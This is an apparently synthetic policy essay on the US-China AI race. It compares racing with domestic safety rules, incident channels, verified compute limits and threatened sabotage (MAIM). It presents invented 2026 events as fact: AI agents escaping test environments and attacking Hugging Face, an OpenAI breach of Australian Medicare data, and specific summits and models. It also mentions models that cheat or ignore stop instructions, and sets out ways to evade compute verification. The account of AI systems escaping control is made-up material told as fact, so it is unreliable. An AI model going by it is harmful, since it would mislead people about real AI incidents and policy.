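In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, disaster can be more likely when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 50% when neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. It rises to 67% when both teams know both. A team that learns its rival is just behind has a strong reason to cut corners on safety, while a team without this information has to guess how close the race is. This suggests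 that published rankings of American and Chinese models could make a race more dangerous.

Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can prevent teams from building the trust they need for an agreement. This matters because, in every version of the RAND model, a country that expects its rival to accelerate wants to accelerate too, so two countries that would both prefer restraint may race because neither can see what the other is doing.

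Which information a company hides matters most. Keeping a model's weights and training methods secret protects the lead and makes it harder for criminals to copy the model. Hiding test failures and security incidents protects the company's reputation but leaves outsiders unable to judge the danger. A company could report that an agent had escaped its test environment, and how the company stopped it, without explaining how to build the agent.

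### Whether American racing would make China race

If Beijing isn't currently racing to superintelligence, as much of the evidence suggests, an American effort to win could lead it to start. The belief that a race was inevitable would then have helped to cause one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that Chinese leaders who saw the United States racing might conclude that they had to race to avoid being dominated. They might also decide that mutual restraint was impossible, even if American leaders would have accepted it.

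Rendall and colleagues make the same argument, and find that so far only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. The agreement between the two papers counts for less because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum co-wrote both. Rendall and colleagues also note that American policy isn't consistent, since a government fully committed to the race would be unlikely to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China.

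A country that wrongly believes it is behind a rival may race to catch up, as the United States did during the Cold War. In the late 1950s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missiles faster than the United States, so they expanded their own programme. By the early 1960s it was clear that America had been ahead. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* uses this "missile gap" to argue that merely perceiving an AI race could lead companies and governments to neglect safety. The comparison is imperfect because evaluators can test many Chinese models, while American officials had to estimate the number of Soviet missiles from limited intelligence. But the alarm over Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows that people can still take one impressive result as proof that the United States has lost its lead.

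If China responded, an American effort would achieve less. In the break-even example, the effort raised the chance of a US win by 20 percentage points. Suppose China's response cut that gain to 5 points. The effort would then reduce the chance of catastrophic misuse by only 0.75 points, while American developers would still be cutting corners on safety. Chinese developers would cut corners too, adding a risk that the original calculation left out.

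Supporters of racing can reply that China will race anyway once it has enough chips, in which case American restraint would only help it. Nobody can rule this out. But export controls helped push Beijing to try to make its own chips, which shows that American actions influence Chinese policy. For now, the controls do slow Chinese AI.

Boasts about "global dominance" are harder to defend, because they give Chinese officials a reason to fear American AI without getting American developers any more chips. A government that wanted to win at the lowest risk would keep the measures that slow its rival or protect its own laboratories, and drop the language that only frightens Beijing.

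### Safety work that does not slow the leader

The most practical reply is that safety and speed often go together. Banks and hospitals won't rely on an AI agent they can't trust with their records, so a company that makes its agents more reliable may sell them sooner and to more customers. Better security also stops rivals from stealing the model. If the United States wants its companies and armed forces to adopt AI quickly, it has reason to spend more on making AI safe.

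Carelessness can also cause delays. Abraham and colleagues note that faster development might cause small accidents, and that a public backlash could then slow a country down. Something similar happened to OpenAI in 2026, when it paused some of its training after the attack on Hugging Face. Turning on the monitoring it had left off would probably have delayed the company less.

A small change to the model of Armstrong and colleagues shows how much difference this could make. They assume that any increase in safety slows a team down. Suppose instead that only safety above 0.3 does. A trailing team then gains no speed by going below 0.3, so a leader with a lead of 0.2 can choose a safety level of 0.5 without being overtaken, compared with 0.2 in the original model at an enmity of 1. The chance of disaster falls from 80% to 50%, with the same lead and enmity.

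But customers won't pay for every kind of safety. They notice when an agent deletes their files, but they can't easily tell whether a company has reduced a small chance of a worldwide catastrophe. They also have no say over models that a company uses only for its own research, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Some precautions inevitably slow a company down, especially stopping training when a test gives a worrying result.

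Competition with China is no reason to oppose a precaution that doesn't slow US AI development. A law requiring companies to report serious incidents, for instance, would take some staff time but would hardly delay the next model. Officials who reject such a law for fear of losing the race should be able to show how many weeks of delay it would cause. If a precaution would cause a real delay, they should also estimate how much that delay would reduce the chance of a US win, and compare that reduction with the protection lost by rejecting the precaution.

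## Compare winning with other safeguards

Anyone who calls an American victory the main safeguard ranks it above every alternative. Four alternatives are worth comparing with it: domestic safety rules, limited cooperation with China, a verified agreement to stop building more advanced AI, and threats to sabotage any project that goes too far. They differ in which catastrophes they could prevent, how much they would reduce the American lead, and whether they would still work if Beijing refused to take part.

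### Safety rules at home

American opponents of AI regulation often argue that regulating would help China win. Lawfare quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that the way to beat China is to "outrace them in innovation" without European-style rules, along with similar statements from industry lobbyists who supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. None of these statements includes an estimate of how much a safety law would reduce the US lead.

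In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of rules about alignment and hostile superintelligence, leaving out rules about bias or copyright. He calculated that safety testing might add 0.1% to the cost of a model. People who worked at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1% of training costs for everything together. Strange Loop Canon's critical reply, *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, summarises his comparison of this cost with the American advantage in compute, which he puts at about ten to one. A 1% cost would reduce that advantage to about 9.9 to one, while decisions about export controls could move it anywhere from 30 to one down to 1.7 to one. Alexander concludes that the effect of safety rules is "too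 small to matter", and that they might even help the United States.

An advantage in chips is not the same as an advantage in time, however. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives the United States about five times China's compute but a lead of only three to six months. Suppose that each doubling of the compute advantage adds the same number of months, m. These figures then put m between 1.3 and 2.6, and rules that add a fraction r to a developer's costs shorten the lead by

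m × log₂(1 + r).

| Change | Lead lost |
|---|---|
| Safety rules add 1% to costs | About half a day to a day |
| Safety rules add 10% to costs | 5 to 11 days |
| Safety rules double costs | 1.3 to 2.6 months |
| The compute advantage falls from 30 to one to 1.7 to one | 5 to 11 months |

This is only a rough guide, since a lead also depends on copying and on the quality of researchers, but it supports Alexander's comparison. On these numbers, a politician who opposes a testing law for fear of China, but wants to sell China the best American chips, is trying to save a day of the US lead while giving up most of a year of it.

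The critic at Strange Loop Canon objects that the cost stays at 1 or 2% only if the testers can work without involving anyone else, which no real organisation manages. Engineers have to answer the testers' questions and wait for approval, so every experiment takes longer. Alexander replied there that his 1% already includes this extra work and delay, which he had counted as complexity, staff and delay.

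The two are partly arguing about different burdens. A company pays for a test once per model, but it loses more time every year to anything that slows its daily research. If rules made a company work 5% more slowly, it would lose 18 days a year, or almost two months over three years. That is far more than Alexander's estimate implies, though it would still leave most of an eight-month lead. His 1% is an informal guess by unnamed employees, and nobody seems to have measured the figure.

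In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, a reader also objected that some safety advocates want to cap the compute in each training run at the level of the last frontier models, a burden that would grow with every chip a company bought. Alexander had guessed that the next demands, for outside audits and checks on where chips are, might add another 1% to costs. Another reader answered that location checks would mean redesigning how companies sell chips and run data centres.

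Another comment distinguishes "light" rules, which a country can sensibly adopt alone, from "heavy" ones, such as an order to stop advancing the frontier, which make little sense without an international agreement. Alexander's estimate is a good defence of light rules, including requirements to test models, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, but it doesn't show that heavy rules would be cheap. Location checks fall between the two, because they could be expensive but would make it harder to smuggle chips to China.

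Critics of regulation also cite Europe, which passed an AI law and has a weak AI industry. Europe's technology companies were behind America's long before that law, so the comparison can't show how much damage the law did.

Domestic rules mainly reduce the risk of losing control of an American system. For instance, a law could have required OpenAI to turn on the monitoring it left off before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Rules can also make American models harder for criminals to misuse or steal, and outside audits make it harder for a company to hide an abuse of power. Domestic rules don't directly limit the Chinese government's use of AI. Their great advantage is that the US can adopt them without China's consent, and they apply to the companies whose models reach dangerous capabilities first.

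### Three years of talks with China

American and Chinese leaders first discussed the dangers of AI at a high level in Woodside, California, in 2023. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that when their delegations met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese officials dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Even so, the two governments agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

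Sullivan advised Trump's team to continue the talks, but says it showed little interest. Its interest grew in the spring of 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing. In September the two sides held what China's commerce ministry called their first dialogue on AI, as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

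Later that month, Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both sides' official texts. Another exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, notes that the White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share.

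In a speech in early November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also said they would advance the dialogue when Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

At that meeting, on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to work together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told the wider summit that he opposed global regulation of AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting mentions no specific safety mechanism.

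The next day, Bessent said in an interview that Trump and Xi had reached a firmer agreement that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which operations count as major.

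Trump also told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place as a separate meeting. Trump and Xi are likely to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

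The US and Chinese governments could barely discuss the risks of AI in 2024, and now they raise them at every summit. But by the end of November 2026 they had made no public agreement that would slow AI developers or that either government could verify.

### What limited cooperation could do

An incident channel would do most to prevent an accidental war. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and shut down a hospital in Shanghai, Chinese officials might mistake it for an attack and retaliate, unless Washington could quickly tell them what had happened and help them stop the agent.

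VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes experts on what such a channel would need. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, thinks a likely reason to use it would be an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country. Both governments would first have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Kyle Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks. The channel should work better for accidents, since a government has a reason to explain its own mistakes but is unlikely to announce its own attacks.

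OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, which illustrates Triolo's point about company reports. A hotline between Washington and Beijing would have been useless during that time, because neither government would have known there was anything to report. Such cooperation therefore depends on domestic rules for company reporting.

The United States would keep almost all of its lead if it cooperated with China on safety. An official can warn that an AI agent has escaped and explain how to block it without revealing how to build one. Shared tests are a little more sensitive, because a good test of hacking skill also helps a developer train a model to hack better. Safety research can be the most revealing. Training models on human feedback, for example, began partly as safety research and then helped make chatbots useful enough to sell. The two countries could start by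 sharing methods for detecting when a model cheats or ignores an instruction to stop, and leave out methods that would mainly make models more capable.

Some of this work doesn't need China's agreement. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) suggest that the US government pay to repair flaws in open-source software on a large scale. The repairs would show that the American lead could benefit other countries, and they would protect American and Chinese users from criminals even if Beijing ignored the gesture.

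But limited cooperation leaves the largest dangers in place. A warning after an accident doesn't make the next model better aligned, and a shared test protects nobody if developers can release models that fail it.

### A verified limit on frontier development

Only an agreement to limit frontier development would directly address both the race and the systems most likely to escape control. If neither country trained a superintelligence, neither could lose control of one or use one to dominate the other. The agreement would do less about existing models, which criminals and governments could keep using.

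The effect of an agreement to limit AI on the American lead would depend on its terms. A common ceiling would let China catch up and then stop both countries, so the lead would disappear. A freeze would stop each country where it was and preserve the lead. The United States would prefer a freeze and China a ceiling, and that disagreement could be as hard to settle as any question about inspections.

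Brundage and Werner expect the two sides to verify their promises by tracking how they use computing power. They suggest learning from the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites.

Inspectors could begin with the chips. Few factories can make the most advanced ones, so inspectors should be able to count them as they leave and keep a register of their owners. Each chip could then answer signals from computers at known places. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres per millisecond. Since the signal has to go there and back, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. That might be enough to show that a chip sold to Singapore had not ended up in Beijing, but not to identify the building it was in.

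Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. If each chip and its share of the cooling draws 1.4 kilowatts, a site with 100,000 chips needs 140 megawatts, and satellites could spot the power lines and cooling equipment. Inspectors could also visit declared sites at random. If a fraction f of many sites are breaking the rules and inspectors visit n of them, the chance that they visit at least one offender is

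1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With 5% of sites breaking the rules, 45 visits would give a chance of about 90%.

Even inside the right data center, inspectors would need records of each large job to know what the chips were doing, and would have to rerun samples to confirm that the records were accurate. Reinforcement learning can look like ordinary service to customers, because the model spends much of its time producing answers. Companies and governments would also fear that inspectors were stealing their methods.

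A country could evade such a system by hiding chips it bought before the agreement, making new ones in an undeclared factory, or dividing a training run among many small sites. Making chips secretly becomes easier as China's own chip industry grows. Better methods are even harder to control, because a researcher with a good idea can lower the compute that a dangerous model requires without buying anything.

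A simple example shows what cheating would achieve. Suppose a country hides 5% of the compute that the largest project was using when the agreement began, and better methods halve the compute needed for the same result every year. The secret project would then match the original one after

log₂(1 / 0.05) ≈ 4.3 years.

If it hid 25%, it would need only two years. The agreement could be worthwhile even if inspectors missed some chips, since four years is longer than any slowdown Amodei has proposed. But the agreement would only delay the danger, and somebody would have to use that time to work on safety.

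Without China, there would be no such agreement, and the United States could slow down only about as much as its lead allowed. China's first reply to Amodei's September call for pacing was discouraging. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun as saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reports that Global Times called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

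Chinese officials were replying to an essay by Anthropic's CEO that also warned of the "grave danger" of a Chinese lead and asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China. Castillo and Chan (2026) note in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* that Xi has called for a global framework for governing AI, and that China's minister of state security wants a system for managing AI risks set up sooner. The reply shows that Beijing rejects a slowdown designed to keep it behind. We don't know how it would respond to equal limits, because Washington hasn't offered any. Trump's refusal to slow down is at least as large an obstacle to such limits as anything Chinese officials have said.

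### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a safeguard that requires no trust between rivals. They expect that no great power would allow a rival to build superintelligence alone, because the rival would either dominate everyone else or lose control of the system. Each power would therefore sabotage a rival's project before it succeeded, and knowing this, none would try. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

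Sabotage could escalate in steps. A government might start by spying on a project, then covertly corrupt a training run, then openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre's power supply, and finally bomb the building. *Superintelligence Strategy* advises governments to make these steps clear to one another in advance and to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. The paper combines deterrence with strict controls to keep advanced chips and model weights from terrorists, and with investment in American industry.

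MAIM is hard to reconcile with the stronger forms of the leadership argument, although its proponents want the United States to stay competitive. The United States could lead by some months, but any attempt to turn that lead into a decisive strategic advantage would provoke sabotage by rivals. If the threat of sabotage deterred such attempts, it would reduce both the risk of losing control of AI in a reckless rush to superintelligence and the risk that the winner would abuse its power.

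Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. A government can recognise a missile launch, but it may not be able to tell when a rival's AI has started to improve itself rapidly. It could therefore strike too late, or attack a data centre that was serving ordinary customers. Nuclear deterrence also relies on the threat of retaliation, whereas MAIM requires a government to attack a country that hasn't attacked anyone and hope that this nuclear-armed rival won't strike back.

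Sabotage might not achieve much either. Developers keep copies of their models and can move the work to another site, so a saboteur would have to succeed repeatedly. If each attempt had an 80% chance of success, the chance of five successes in a row would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

A threatened government might not respond by holding back. Brundage and Werner suggest that if Beijing came to see American AI as a threat to the Communist Party's rule, it could bring forward plans to invade Taiwan, attack weak points in the chip supply chain, or merge its AI companies into one national champion to overtake the United States. The first two would be acts of war, and the third would speed up the race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could answer that they are describing what governments will do anyway, and that clear rules for sabotage are better than improvised ones. That would justify planning for sabotage,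 but it gives little reason to depend on it as a safeguard.

### The case against cooperation

The best evidence for opponents of cooperation comes from the talks between the US and China. Bill Drexel wrote *Promethean Rivalry*, a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In the Washington Examiner's *The world-shattering effects of the US-China AI race*, the economist Sebastien Laye summarises Drexel's view as being that only a clear American lead over China will make the future safe. Laye shares Drexel's worry that direct cooperation on catastrophic risks has been an illusion, and he blames China's refusal to compromise in diplomacy.

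The failed meeting in Switzerland fits this view. So does China's political system, in which officials who report bad news risk punishment. Chinese officials concealed the spread of SARS in 2003, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to be more honest about an escaped AI system. An agreement that only one side kept would be worse for the United States than no agreement.

But doubts about Beijing's honesty weaken the case for agreements that rely on trust much more than the case for an incident channel, which does little harm if the other side stays silent, or for a limit with inspections. They also don't show that a US lead would serve the same purpose. A Chinese laboratory a year behind the frontier could still lose control of its own system, and if Chinese officials are likely to hide the first signs, other countries have more reason to want agreed ways of finding out. Laye himself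 is open to talks on military AI and nuclear command.

Elliot Leavy's *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026) argues that a country can win the race either by making the open-weight model that everyone builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan would reduce America's chances of doing either. Open-weight models can't meet a requirement that their developer be able to withdraw them. Leavy says China already leads in open-weight models, citing three billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models in six months.

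He is right that strict release rules would restrict American open-weight models more than closed ones. Losing that market would cost the United States money and influence, but it isn't one of the five catastrophes, and more American open-weight releases would give criminals more models to use. Leavy's charge about superintelligence is sound if a slowdown sets the United States back by more than its lead and China keeps going at full speed. It doesn't apply to a testing law that causes a delay of a few days. Beijing also quickly rejected a slowdown on Amodei's terms, which would be odd if the slowdown were a gift.

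Other opponents accept that an agreement is desirable but would postpone it. Anthropic, for example, expects safety talks to go better once the United States is well ahead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, says China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. This complicates any talks, because a government that expects to win has little reason to agree to stop.

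Events in 2026 give this some support. Talks revived after an American company produced a model with hacking skills that no Chinese company had matched. However, the Los Angeles Times attributes the revival to alarm in both capitals, and Washington's attitude had changed more than Beijing's. The same events also fit the theory that governments negotiate when they are frightened.

The nuclear record suggests that a large lead can make it harder to agree on limits. In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, it proposed international control under the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union rejected limits that would have left it without a bomb, and tested one three years later. The two countries signed their first agreement to limit strategic weapons in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal. A country that is far behind may see a limit as a way to keep it behind. Sullivan describes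 Beijing's reaction to American proposals in these terms.

As its lead grows, the United States also has less need for a deal, and a president can more easily say that victory is close. The lead could still help in negotiations if Washington were willing to offer something, such as access to chips, in exchange for Chinese restraint. That would mean giving up part of the lead, which people who want to bargain from strength should be prepared to do.

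### Which safeguards fit with a lead

The United States can adopt testing, incident reports, laboratory security and an incident channel while trying to stay ahead. Based on the estimates above, the rules would probably delay it by days or weeks, and better security could save more time than that by preventing a theft.

Export controls are less compatible with talks, but they don't rule talks out. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. Three days later Xi still called for coordination on AI safety. The controls would conflict more with negotiations over limits on AI, because China would probably ask the US to end them.

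A verified freeze could preserve an existing lead, but a country that obeys it cannot widen that lead. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) conflicts with any attempt to gain a decisive advantage, because it uses the threat of sabotage to deter such attempts.

The table compares the direct effect of each safeguard, assuming that people carry it out competently.

| Safeguard | Misuse by a rival state | Misuse by criminals or terrorists | Abuse of power by the winner | War | Loss of control |
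|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US lead | Helps most in cyber security, for as long as it lasts | Delays it, if American models stay secure | Can make it worse | Could deter or provoke it | Helps only if developers use the time for safety |
| Domestic rules | Help only by preventing theft | Help with American models | Help if outsiders can inspect | Little effect | Help with American systems |
| Limited cooperation | Little effect | Helps through shared repairs and tests | Little effect | Helps prevent accidental war | Helps contain accidents |
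| Verified limits | Stop it growing, but not current misuse | Stop new dangers, but not existing models | Help, since nobody can pull far ahead | Help if both sides trust the checks | Help most, while they hold |
| Threatened sabotage | Little effect | Little effect | Helps if the threat works | Can make it more likely | Helps if the threat works |
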